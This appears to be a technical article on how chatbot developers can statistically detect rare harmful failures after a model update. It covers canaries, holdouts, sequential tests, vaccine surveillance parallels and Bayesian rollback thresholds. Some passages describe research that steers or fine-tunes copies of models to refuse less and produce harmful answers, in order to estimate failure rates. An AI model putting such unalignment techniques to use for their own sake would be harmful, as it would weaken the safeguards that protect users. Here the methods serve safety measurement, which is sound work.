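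A developer can also test the grader on known failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* tested 21 graders on 570 invented failures. The weakest grader caught only 73.3% of them before calibration, and all 21 caught every failure afterwards. These failures were egregious, so a grader that catches them all may still miss subtle ones. A developer would also need borderline examples written in the style of each model.

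Kaur points out that the failure rate depends on the scoring rule. A stricter rule that also counts borderline replies finds more failures, and can make a harm measurable when the test can't practically be made large enough otherwise. If borderline replies are ten times as common as serious failures and both double, the company needs only a tenth of the traffic to detect the change in borderline replies. But it then has to assume that serious failures rise along with borderline ones.

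### When one user has many failures

Suppose 1 in 10,000 users is in a long crisis, and the old model fails in a tenth of their conversations and in nobody else's. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, as before. A 1% canary or holdout of 100,000 people contains about ten of these vulnerable users. If everyone has one conversation a day, the group will have about 90 failures after 90 days. That is less data than it seems, because all 90 come from about ten people. If chance had put 15 vulnerable people in the group, the count would be about 135 with no change in the model.

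Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect,

**1 + (m − 1)ρ,**

where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between two conversations of the same user. For a rare failure, ρ is roughly the chance that another of the user's conversations fails, given that one has. In the example it is 0.1. The design effect is therefore 1.6 after a week, 2.3 after two weeks and 9.9 after 90 days. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations they are worth. The 9 million conversations of a 90-day, 1% holdout are worth only about 910,000.

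When failures cluster, the time a 1% canary or holdout needs to detect a doubling of the failure rate rises from nine days to 91. The half-and-half test is barely affected, because its 3.6 million conversations come from 3.6 million different people within the first day. Adding users therefore helps much more than waiting longer. If a company ignores clustering and aims for a 5% false alarm rate, it will get about 14% in a two-week test and 30% in a 90-day holdout.

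The correlation of 0.1 is invented, but a company can estimate its own from its logs by checking how often users with one failure have another. The correlation probably weakens as conversations get further apart, because crises end, and this would make the 90-day figure too pessimistic. Heavy users, some of whom talk to a chatbot dozens of times a day, make the design effect larger.

Randomly assigning conversations, rather than users, to models would remove most of this noise, because each vulnerable person would talk to both models. But the company could then blame one model for a failure that the other had helped cause, and harm from weeks of contact with one model would not show up as a difference between the models. So the company should assign users and allow for clustering in the analysis.

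The company can use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the difference between the arms is. It repeatedly draws a random set of users, with replacement, keeps all of each user's conversations, and recalculates the difference. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty. A simpler method is to count users who had at least one failure, but this can hide repeated harm. If a vulnerable user has one conversation a day and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the user has a 96% chance of at least one failure over 30 days. Doubling the failure rate to 20% raises that chance to 99.9%, so the number of affected users grows by only 4%. The company should report both the number of failures and the number of affected users.

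### Spending a grading budget

When grading costs more than collecting conversations, the grading budget determines the size of the test. Suppose the company can afford to grade 1.8 million transcripts per arm. At 10 million conversations a day, a test that splits traffic evenly collects that many in about nine hours. A 1% holdout collects only 100,000 a day, so it takes 18 days.

The company can then grade all of the holdout's conversations and an equally large random sample from the other 99% of users, spread over the same 18 days. If conversations are independent, this comparison takes longer than the half-and-half test but has the same 80% power for the same number of graded transcripts. Clustering weakens that result, because the holdout's 1.8 million transcripts come from only 100,000 people.

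Equal samples need the least grading, but the company can get an answer sooner by grading more conversations from the rest of its users. The next table shows the effect if the new model doubles the failure rate.

| Graded from other users for each one from the holdout | Days to detect a doubling | Transcripts graded | Excess failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3.6 million | 1,800 |
| 2 | 14 | 4.1 million | 1,300 |
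| 4 | 11 | 5.6 million | 1,100 |
| 99 (all) | 9 | 91 million | 900 |

Grading four transcripts from outside the holdout for each one inside it looks like the best compromise, since grading 2 million extra transcripts prevents nearly 700 failures. Grading everything would prevent about 200 more but require grading 85 million further transcripts. In a canary, each extra day causes only one excess failure, so grading equal numbers from the two groups is good enough.

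### Grading the riskiest conversations

A company can save far more by choosing which conversations to grade. Suppose 1% of conversations open with a message that mentions self-harm or despair, and 90% of the failures occur in these. If each arm had 2 million conversations, a classifier that is cheap to run could pick out these 20,000 per arm. They would contain about 18 failures with the old model and 36 with the new one if the failure rate doubled. The company could detect the doubling by grading 40,000 transcripts instead of 3.6 million, but would need about 10% more traffic.

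The classifier should see only the opening message, because the user writes it before the model replies. Later messages depend on what the model has said, so using them to select conversations could introduce a difference between the arms. Concentrating on risky conversations also reduces false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the grader would wrongly flag only two conversations per arm, although harmless conversations about self-harm are probably harder to grade than others.

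This approach misses failures in conversations that looked safe, such as when a new model brings up suicide unprompted. To cover them, the company can use stratified sampling, in which it divides the conversations into groups called strata, grades a different share of each and weights the results accordingly. If it grades one in 100 of the conversations that looked safe, it counts each failure it finds there as 100 failures.

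The estimated total is then correct on average but unstable, because each failure found among the ordinary conversations adds 100 to it. The estimate is most precise when the share graded in each stratum is proportional to the square root of its failure rate. Here the risky conversations fail about 900 times as often as the ordinary ones, so a company that grades all the risky ones should grade about one in 30 of the others. Even then, the sample of ordinary conversations is mainly useful for detecting large, unexpected changes.

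### Making the model fail more often

Researchers can also make failures more common by altering the model and then correct for the change. This is importance sampling. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 100,000 attempts, and an altered copy gives the same answer once in ten. Each dangerous answer from the copy then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. If the copy answers 1,000 times and fails 100 times, the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. In general, each failing answer has the weight

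**probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model.**

The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. But if the altered model rarely produces one of the original's common kinds of failure, most samples will miss that kind, and the occasional sample that includes it will give it a very large weight.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made models less likely to refuse by adding a vector to their internal activations, then used importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered models would respond harmfully. They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 attempts at each, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.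 Importance sampling gave similar estimates to repeated attempts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, although they tested only 20 questions for each.

Their method needs examples of harmful and harmless answers, and some failures during tuning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents iterative unalignment, which can start without an observed failure. This method trains a copy of the model to increase a signal related to the failure, such as the probability of a dangerous command, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. It then reweights the copy's answers as before.

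Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text, because the true probability of such an event can be calculated. For ten-token texts and events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 350 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed 87 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 samples for each event, so the method is worthwhile only for very rare events. For one sequence of words that occurred once in 10,000 texts, it took more than twice as much computing as direct sampling.

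In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) instead repeatedly rewrite the end of a text, favouring versions closer to the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own word events, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a third method, which uses the fact that safety training often makes a failure rarer. At each word, ALE compares the model's probabilities before and after the training. It reverses the change and keeps going in that direction until failures are common. An automatic scan chooses how far to go, without any grading. Researchers then grade about 1,000 answers at that point and extrapolate back to the failure rates of the original models.

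Let α measure the distance, with α = −1 for the trained model, 0 for the untrained one and α* for the point where the grading takes place. If P* is the failure rate at that point, the estimate at any other point β is

**P(β) = P* × e^((β − α*)s),**

where s here is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. ALE calculates the slope from the word probabilities of the failing answers, so it needs only one graded batch. It assumes that the line stays straight all the way back.

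In one test, Qwen3-8B completed a line of code that compares two secret tokens and must not leak information through its running time. At the chosen point, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. Measuring the original rates directly took a few hundred thousand answers. Across 41 such rates, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, and estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.4. On longer pieces of code, the worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. One importance sampling estimate from the same answers was almost 80 times too low, because the altered model hadn't written the kinds of failure that mattered. All the tests used fixed prompts, short pieces of code and versions of one small model.

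### Comparing two deployed models

A developer that has the weights of two models could compare them by running importance sampling or iterative unalignment on each with the same prompts. With 128 samples, however, iterative unalignment is typically accurate only to within a factor of about 15 for the rarest events, so it can't reliably detect a doubling of the failure rate. More samples reduce the error, but Yang and colleagues didn't compare any accuracy level stricter than a factor of about three. Importance sampling looks more suitable for failures around 1 in 10,000, though Angell and colleagues didn't test whether it could detect a doubling.

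ALE can estimate both models' failure rates from one batch, but only if the models divide text into the same tokens and the difference between the models affects the failure. A new model made by training the old one further would often meet these conditions. In one coding task, training had cut the failure rate 80-fold, but ALE's estimates implied a 52-fold cut. An error of that size could hide a 50% rise in the failure rate. The equation also makes the ratio between the two models' failure rates depend entirely on the slope at a distant point. As published, ALE gives this estimate only when the slope implies that training made the failure rarer. A developer checking whether training made the failure more common would have to run ALE in the opposite direction as well.

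These methods all estimate how often a model fails on particular prompts, not how often it fails in ordinary use, and small changes in wording can greatly change the estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. A developer could reduce this problem by taking prompts from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did for their replays, and estimating each model's chance of failure on every prompt. That would reveal rare failures in single replies before release. To cover longer conversations, the developer would also need a realistic simulation of how users respond, which Angell and colleagues leave to future work.

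## How can a holdout be watched continuously without too many false alarms?

A company that keeps a holdout for 90 days will look at the results before day 90, because it needs to know in the first week if the new model is harming people. But a test designed for a single look produces too many false alarms when the company repeats it every week.

### Why weekly checks raise more false alarms

Suppose the new model fails exactly as often as the old one, and every week the company applies an ordinary two-sided test, with a 5% false alarm rate, to all the data so far. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced checks and 19% after ten. If each check used only new data, the chance after ten would be 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). It is lower here because each check shares most of its data with the one before.

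The chance of a false alarm keeps growing for as long as the company keeps checking. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, a paper on the software company Adobe's testing service, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) simulated 10,000 tests between two identical versions. With continued checking, the false alarm rate of an ordinary test approached 100%.

Medical researchers often limit false alarms by fixing the number of looks at the data in advance and using a stricter threshold at each one. With ten looks, a false alarm rate of about 1.1% at each keeps the total at 5%. But if a newspaper links a chatbot to a death, the developer will want to look at the data that day, and Maharaj and colleagues point out that the timing of the looks must not depend on the data. The developer also can't extend such a test past its planned end.

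### A test that the company can check at any time

Consider again the 1% canary with 100,000 conversations a day and an old failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The other 99% of users give an accurate estimate of the old rate, so the company expects one canary failure a day if nothing has changed. Let m be the number of failures expected so far and k the number observed. The probability of k failures is e^(−m)mᵏ/k! if the rate is unchanged and e^(−2m)(2m)ᵏ/k! if it has doubled. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio,

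**2ᵏ × e^(−m).**

Each failure doubles the ratio, and each day without one divides it by about 2.7. The company raises an alarm as soon as the ratio reaches 20, which means the observed count is 20 times as probable under a doubled rate as under the old one.

To see why repeated looks don't cause too many false alarms here, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the rate has doubled, so that her money always equals the likelihood ratio. If the rate has not changed, her bets are fair, because the average of 2ᵏe^(−m) over all possible counts is e^(−2m) × Σ(2m)ᵏ/k!, which is exactly 1. If more than one in 20 such gamblers reached $20 at some point and stopped there, their money alone would bring the average above $1, which is impossible in a fair game. So if the rate has not changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the company watches and however often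 it looks. This result is called Ville's inequality. The actual chance here is about 4%, because the last failure usually takes the ratio past 20.

| Failures expected at the old rate (days of canary) | Failures needed for an alarm, checking at any time | Failures needed at a single planned look | Average count if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
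| 10 | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| 20 | 34 | 29 | 40 |

A company that checks continuously needs a slightly higher alarm threshold than one that looks only once. If the new model doubles the failure rate, the alarm comes after 8.4 days on average. The chance of an alarm within nine days is about 68%, compared with 80% for a single planned look on day nine, and continuous checking takes about 12 days to reach 80%. Continuous checking helps much more when the new model is far worse than expected. If the new model fails ten times as often as the old one, the alarm comes after about 13 hours and five excess failures, whereas a company that waited for its planned look would have about 80.

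A gambler who bets on a doubling can lose her money if the true rise is smaller. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows only if the rate has risen by more than 44% (1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44), so this test would probably never detect a 20% rise. The company can fix this by splitting the $1 equally among several bets, for example that the rate is 1.2, 1.5, 2 or 4 times the old one. For a rate r times the old one, the likelihood ratio is rᵏe^(−(r−1)m). The gambler's money is then the average of the four ratios. The combined bet is still fair, so the threshold stays at 20. If the rate has doubled, the alarm comes after at most 12 days on average instead of 8.4.

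The 5% guarantee depends on failures being independent. Five failures in the first 11 hours would trigger an alarm, and a single user in a long crisis could cause all five unless the company counts only each user's first failure. The company also has to include the grader's false positives in m, or they will look like a rise in failures.

### Holdouts and even splits

In a holdout the old model has the small group, so the company looks for fewer failures than it expected. Let m now be the number of failures that the rest of the traffic predicts for the holdout if both models fail equally often. If the new model fails twice as often, the holdout should have only m/2. The likelihood ratio becomes

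**e^(m/2) / 2ᵏ,**

which reaches 20 when m is at least 6 + 1.39k. A holdout with no failures gives an alarm once the company expected six, and a holdout with five failures gives one once it expected 13. When the company expects 18, it needs to find eight or fewer, compared with ten or fewer at a single planned look that keeps the false alarm rate below 5%. If the new model has doubled the failure rate, a 1% holdout takes about ten days on average to raise the alarm, and by then there have been about 970 excess failures.

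In this form of the test, a logging fault can look like harm because the ratio rises whenever the holdout has no failures. If the company accidentally stops recording the holdout's failures, it will get an alarm after six days even though neither model has changed. It can guard against this by planting a few known failures in both arms and checking that the grader finds them.

With an even split, neither arm is large enough to predict the other accurately. The company can instead look at which arm each failure falls in, which doesn't require knowing the old rate. If the models are equally safe, half the failures fall in the new arm, and if the new model fails twice as often, two-thirds do. Each failure in the new arm therefore multiplies the ratio by 4/3, and each failure in the old arm multiplies it by 2/3. If the rate has doubled, the ratio reaches 20 after about 55 failures on average,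 or nine hours at 10 million conversations a day.

### Many kinds of failure

Tracking many kinds of failure increases false alarms, as repeated looks do, and the two effects combine. With ten weekly looks at each of 20 kinds of failure, an ordinary two-sided test would give about four false signals for an update that changes nothing, and roughly half of them would suggest harm.

The company can allow a 0.25% chance of a false alarm for each of the 20 kinds of failure, as in a test with a single look. To do that here, it raises the threshold from 20 to 400. A 1% canary then takes about 16 days on average to detect a doubling in one kind of failure, instead of 8.4.

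The false-alarm allowance doesn't have to be split equally. A company could reserve half of it for help with suicide, which would then need a ratio of 40 to raise an alarm, and share the rest among the other 19 kinds of failure, which would each need 760. If all 20 kinds were equally common, the company would detect a doubling in help with suicide after about ten days and a doubling in any of the others after about 18.

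The company can also average the 20 ratios and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. If only one kind of failure has doubled, the alarm comes no later than it would if the company waited for that failure's own ratio to reach 400. If several kinds have risen together, as might happen when a model becomes more agreeable, the alarm comes sooner. The average doesn't identify which kind of failure rose, but the company can start by investigating the one with the largest ratio.

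None of these corrections covers future releases. A company that starts a new test with each monthly release, and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, will still have a false alarm about once every 20 months.

### Confidence sequences

A likelihood ratio can show that the failure rate has probably risen, but not by how much. Testing platforms usually report a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the difference between the arms. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference at one planned look. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true difference. The company can therefore check the results at any time and stop the test when it likes.

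The intervals have to be wider to achieve this. For an average of n measurements with standard deviation σ, an ordinary interval extends 1.96σ/√n on either side. Maharaj and colleagues use

**σ × √[2(nc² + 1)/(n²c²) × ln(√(nc² + 1)/0.05)],**

where c is a constant, set in advance, that determines the sample size at which the interval is most efficient. At that size it extends about 3.04σ/√n, or 1.55 times as far as the ordinary interval, so it needs 2.4 times as much data to be equally precise. This agrees with their simulations, in which the method needed two to three times the sample of a fixed test to achieve the same power. It costs more than the test for a doubling because it has to cover rises and falls of every size.

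Maharaj and colleagues also analysed 2,089 real tests from Adobe's service. An ordinary test with continuous checking found a significant difference in 901 of them, and confidence sequences confirmed 593 of those. They regard the other 308 as a sign that repeated checking leads to wrong conclusions. But some of those differences may be real, since nobody knows the true effects and confidence sequences are less likely to detect a real difference.

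A confidence sequence can also help a company end a holdout early. Once the upper end of the interval falls below the largest rise the company would accept, the company no longer needs to keep people on the old model for that comparison. But Adobe's formula relies on an approximation that works when there are many events, and Adobe's simulations used events that occurred 10% of the time. A method based on exact counts is safer for a holdout with one failure a day.

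### Testing for a change in overall behaviour

A company can use the same betting argument on test prompts before releasing a new model. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give each prompt to both the old and new models and score the replies, for example for toxicity. A small neural network then bets on which scores came from which model, learning from each batch before betting on the next. If the models behave identically, the network can't win on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying its stake by 20.

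Richter and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's safety training in stages and tried to detect the change from the toxicity of its replies. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further from the original. When they compared each model with itself, the test gave a false alarm in one of 24 runs for Llama 3 and in none for the others. An ordinary test, repeated after every batch, gave two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the three models. That rate is above 5%, but two false alarms are too few to show much.

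The test can detect a change within hundreds of prompts when the whole pattern of scores has shifted. A few hundred prompts would almost never include a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. It also responds to improvements. In one experiment, it detected that a second model translated better than Llama 3, usually after 100 samples. A developer could use it as a quick check that an update hasn't changed behaviour it was supposed to leave alone, with a tolerance set for small changes, but would still need to count failures in a canary or holdout.

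### The rotavirus vaccines

Vaccine researchers have dealt with rare harms for much longer than chatbot developers have. In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a 1999 report from the US public health agency, describes cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in vaccinated infants.

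In trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants in the control group developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The rate was 2.3 times as high among the vaccinated, but the difference was not statistically significant. A significant result was hardly possible with only six cases, because 68% of the infants had the vaccine and all six cases would have fallen in that group about 10% of the time by chance alone.

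By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases among vaccinated infants, about as many as CDC estimated would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose (14 to 16). But many cases go unreported, and 12 of the 15 infants had become ill within a week of a dose. Early results from California and Minnesota also suggested harm, although neither study was large enough to be conclusive. CDC recommended postponing vaccination, partly because the next rotavirus season was still months away in most of the country.

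CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* reports that the agency's advisory committee withdrew the recommendation altogether in October, after more data had come in. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the added risk of intussusception at one or two cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the original trials would have contained only one or two extra cases.

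The maker of RotaTeq, the next vaccine, designed a trial around this one rare harm. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial, which randomly assigned about 70,000 infants to the vaccine or a placebo. After every confirmed case, an independent board checked how the cases were split between the two groups. It could recommend stopping the trial if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk rose above 1.

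The board did not correct for checking the data repeatedly, yet simulations gave only a 6% chance that it would stop the trial if the vaccine was harmless. The chance was low because the researchers expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants. Even if every case in the main 42-day follow-up period was in the vaccine group, the board needed six cases before it could stop the trial. A chatbot company that counts hundreds of failures can't rely on small counts to limit false alarms in this way. Heyse and colleagues also estimated that a trial like theirs would have had at least an 85% chance of stopping RotaShield.

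The trial found a similar risk in both groups. Later surveillance of RotaTeq and a similar vaccine, Rotarix, found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024*. The trial was one of the largest ever run on a vaccine before licensing, but only about 35,000 infants in it received the vaccine. At the rate found by surveillance, less than one extra case would be expected among them, which is too few for the trial to detect.

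### Monitoring vaccines after release

US researchers have monitored new vaccines in near real time since 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. Their usual method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Instead of betting on a doubling, it uses whichever rise fits the data best at each look. If researchers expected m cases and observed a larger number, k, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

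**k ln(k/m) − (k − m).**

This is no longer a fair bet, because the gambler chooses her bet after seeing the result. A threshold of 20 would therefore give too many false alarms. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain how to find a suitable threshold. They simulate a harmless vaccine many times, say a million, record the highest ratio each simulation reaches, and choose a threshold that only 5% of the simulations exceed. Researchers have to set the length of the surveillance in advance. MaxSPRT can also raise an alarm after a single early case, so some teams have required at least two or three cases first.

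MaxSPRT works reasonably well on known harms. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test on six years of records from about 8 million insured people. The method detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs used as harmless controls. Silva and Kulldorff, who compared continuous with periodic monitoring, recommend testing as soon as new data arrive.

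Unlike a chatbot holdout, vaccine surveillance usually has no random control group. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, for example, compares illness rates in vaccinated people with background rates. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how this kind of comparison misled researchers when they first tried sequential tests on US records. An older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier trials had suggested the opposite. The number of recorded seizures had been rising, probably because hospitals and clinics were collecting more data.

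Schuemie and colleagues measured how many false alarms such biases cause. They took 93 conditions that a 2009 swine flu vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe, and looked for a rise in each over nine months, compared with the year before. With no correction, 28.0% of the conditions they could test gave a false alarm. MaxSPRT reduced this to 18.3%. It fell to 5.4% only when they also corrected for bias, using the other conditions as a guide. In this case, the lack of a fair comparison caused more false alarms than the repeated looks did.

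A randomised holdout or canary avoids this problem, but a chatbot company can still use harmless controls. It can compare the arms on something the model cannot affect, such as the share of new users whose first message is about cooking. If the arms differ by more than expected by chance, the random assignment or the logs are probably faulty.

Researchers sometimes count a case by mistake and later reject it. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* shows how to adjust the thresholds for such cases. Cases that researchers discover late can join the next count without raising the false alarm rate. A chatbot company has both kinds, because human reviewers overturn some of the grader's flags and users report failures that the grader missed. Counting only confirmed failures avoids most false entries but delays the alarm. User reports need more care, because people who know they have a new model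 may complain more readily.

Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) concluded from US vaccine monitoring that better data and better comparison groups can prevent some false signals, but others are unavoidable in any active monitoring system. They consider it essential to read patients' records when investigating a signal. A chatbot company can do the equivalent within hours of an alarm by checking the logs and reading the flagged conversations from both arms. If the failures could cause deaths, it should put users back on the old model while it investigates.

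## How is a Bayesian threshold for shipping or rolling back set?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the failures counted so far point to a harmful change. To decide whether to ship or roll back, a company also has to consider how likely a harmful change was before the test, and how much worse it is to keep a harmful model than to withdraw a harmless one. Bayesian decision theory combines all three into a cut-off, which for a rare failure is a count of failures.

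### From costs to a cut-off

Suppose the new model fails either as often as the old one or twice as often, and let P be the probability of a doubling, given the data. Keeping a harmful model costs C_FN (for false negative), and withdrawing a harmless one costs C_FP (for false positive). The expected cost is P × C_FN if the company keeps the model and (1 − P) × C_FP if it rolls back. Rolling back is therefore cheaper when

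**P/(1 − P) > C_FP/C_FN = 1/L.**

The left side is the posterior odds that the change is harmful, and L is the loss from keeping a harmful model divided by the loss from needlessly withholding a harmless one. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same rule for treating patients and states it as a probability threshold. A clinician should act when P exceeds C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP and C_FN are the losses from a false positive and a false negative. This threshold equals 1/(1 + L), so the company should roll back once the probability of harm passes 4.8% if L = 20, or 33% if L = 2.

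The posterior odds are the prior odds, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Kaur divides both sides by the prior odds, which gives a threshold for the evidence itself:

**τ = 1/(L·O₀).**

The company keeps the model only if the likelihood ratio is at most τ. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds, so τ is 0.01. To conclude that the failure rate is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 100, the regulator would need 915 prompts without a failure. To conclude that it is 1 in 20,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the regulator would need 92,097.

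### Eight failures in a canary

Suppose a canary has handled 500,000 conversations. The company expects 5 failures at the old rate of 1 in 100,000, or 10 if the rate has doubled. It gives a doubling a prior probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and sets L at 20, so τ is 9/20, or 0.45.

The canary produces eight failures. The likelihood ratio is 2⁸ × e⁻⁵, or 1.72, so the posterior odds are 1.72/9 = 0.19, a probability of about 16%. That is well above the 4.8% threshold, so the company should roll back. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate would not have raised an alarm, because a harmless model has a 13% chance of producing eight or more failures.

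With m failures expected at the old rate, the company rolls back when the number of failures, k, satisfies

**k > (m + ln τ)/ln 2.**

The right side is 6.06 here, so the company rolls back at seven or more failures. It rolls back at seven even though that count fits the old rate slightly better than a doubled one (the likelihood ratio is 0.86), because its 10% prior was already above the 4.8% threshold before the canary began. It therefore needs evidence of safety before it can release the model.

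| Prior probability of a doubling | Loss ratio | Roll back at | Chance of rolling back a harmless model | Chance of rolling back if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10 failures | 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 2 | 10 failures | 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 20 | 7 failures | 24% | 87% |
| 50% | 20 | 3 failures | 88% | 99.7% |

In the last row, the company would roll back a harmless model 88% of the time. The rule is still correct for those costs and that prior, but a canary this small rarely provides enough evidence to justify shipping. With 2 million conversations and 20 expected failures, the cut-off would be 25 failures, and a harmless model would pass 84% of the time.

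### Putting a number on the loss ratio

A company can estimate L by measuring both costs in failures. Let r₀ be the old failure rate and b the value of the new model's improvements in one conversation, measured in failures. Withdrawing a harmless model loses b per conversation. Keeping a model that doubles the failure rate adds r₀ failures per conversation but preserves the improvements, for a net loss of r₀ − b. The loss ratio is therefore

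**L = r₀/b − 1.**

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a company that sets L = 20 considers one failure as bad as 2.1 million conversations without the improvements. With L = 2, the figure is 300,000 conversations. If the failure is helping with a suicide, 300,000 is hard to defend, and some people would reject 2.1 million too.

This formula assumes that both mistakes last equally long. If engineers could clear a harmless model and release it again in one week, while a harmful one would stay in use for 13 weeks, L would be 13 times as high.

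Kaur proposes a template for safety reports in which developers publish the loss ratio and the prior odds along with the threshold. The company should at least write down the threshold before the canary starts. Otherwise, after seeing eight failures, it can choose a prior that justifies the decision it already wanted to make.

### When the failure rate could have changed by any amount

A real update can raise the failure rate by 20%, triple it or reduce it. Let ρ be the rate ratio. A common prior for a positive quantity like this is the gamma distribution, because it combines easily with Poisson counts. If the prior has mean μ and weight w, its density is proportional to ρ^(wμ−1)e^(−wρ). The probability of k failures when the company expected m at the old rate is proportional to ρᵏe^(−mρ). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with mean

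**(wμ + k)/(w + m).**

The prior therefore works like an earlier canary with w expected failures and wμ observed ones. Its standard deviation is √(μ/w). A company whose past updates had rate ratios averaging 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would set μ = 1 and w = 4. If its next canary has eight failures where five were expected, it would estimate the rate ratio as (4 + 8)/(4 + 5), or 1.33, instead of the raw 1.6.

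| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight, in expected failures | Estimate after 8 failures, 5 expected | Probability that the rate rose by at least half | Estimate after 160 failures, 100 expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.50 | 46% | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 30% | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 1.10 | 3% | 1.48 |

After eight failures, the probability of a 50% rise could be 3% or 46%, depending on the prior, but after 160 failures the estimates from the three priors nearly agree.

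The company compares the expected excess failures with the value of the improvements, and rolls back when the estimated rate ratio exceeds 1 + b/r₀. This threshold is 1.048 if one failure is as bad as 2.1 million conversations without the improvements. The cut-off is then six failures for the two wider priors in the table and seven for the narrowest, so the spread of the prior affects the decision much less than it affects the estimate.

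The mean of the prior matters more. Suppose the company believes its updates usually make the model safer, and uses a prior with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2. The cut-off rises to 11 failures, and the company misses a doubling 58% of the time because the canary is too small to correct a prior that is too optimistic.

These calculations assume that the old rate is well known, as it is when 99% of users still have the old model. If users are split evenly between the models, the company can instead give each model's rate its own gamma distribution, draw many pairs of rates and calculate the ratio for each pair. If failures cluster in a few users, it should first divide both k and m by the design effect.

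### Where a prior can come from

The obvious source for the prior is the company's own record of past releases. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) describes how web companies build this kind of prior, called an empirical Bayes prior. They assume that some share of past changes had no effect and that the effects of the rest follow a bell curve centred on zero, then estimate the share and the width of the curve from old tests.

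Both estimates stabilise after about 200 past tests. A developer that releases a model every month would need nearly 17 years to collect that many. Measuring 20 kinds of failure in each release doesn't make up for the small number of releases, because results from the same release are correlated. A chatbot developer's prior will therefore rest partly on judgement for a long time.

Schultzberg and Frånberg also list three faults that more data of the same kind can't fix, and each has a likely counterpart in chatbot safety:

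- A company may keep records only of tests with significant results. In simulated programmes that tracked ten measures per test, this raised the share of harmless tests with a false positive from 7% to 20%, however many tests the company had on record. A developer that keeps good records only for models it released, and not for those it stopped at the canary, will have a prior that is too optimistic.
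- It may pool different kinds of change, such as small edits to a system prompt and entirely new models.
- It may pool measures that behave differently. Help with self-harm and fabricated facts may not change by similar amounts from one model to the next.

The published record for chatbots is short, but it suggests that large changes are common. Williams and colleagues measured changes in OpenAI's rates of disallowed content, and nearly half were by a factor of at least 1.5. Some of these were decreases, but a prior probability of 1% for a large increase would still be hard to justify.

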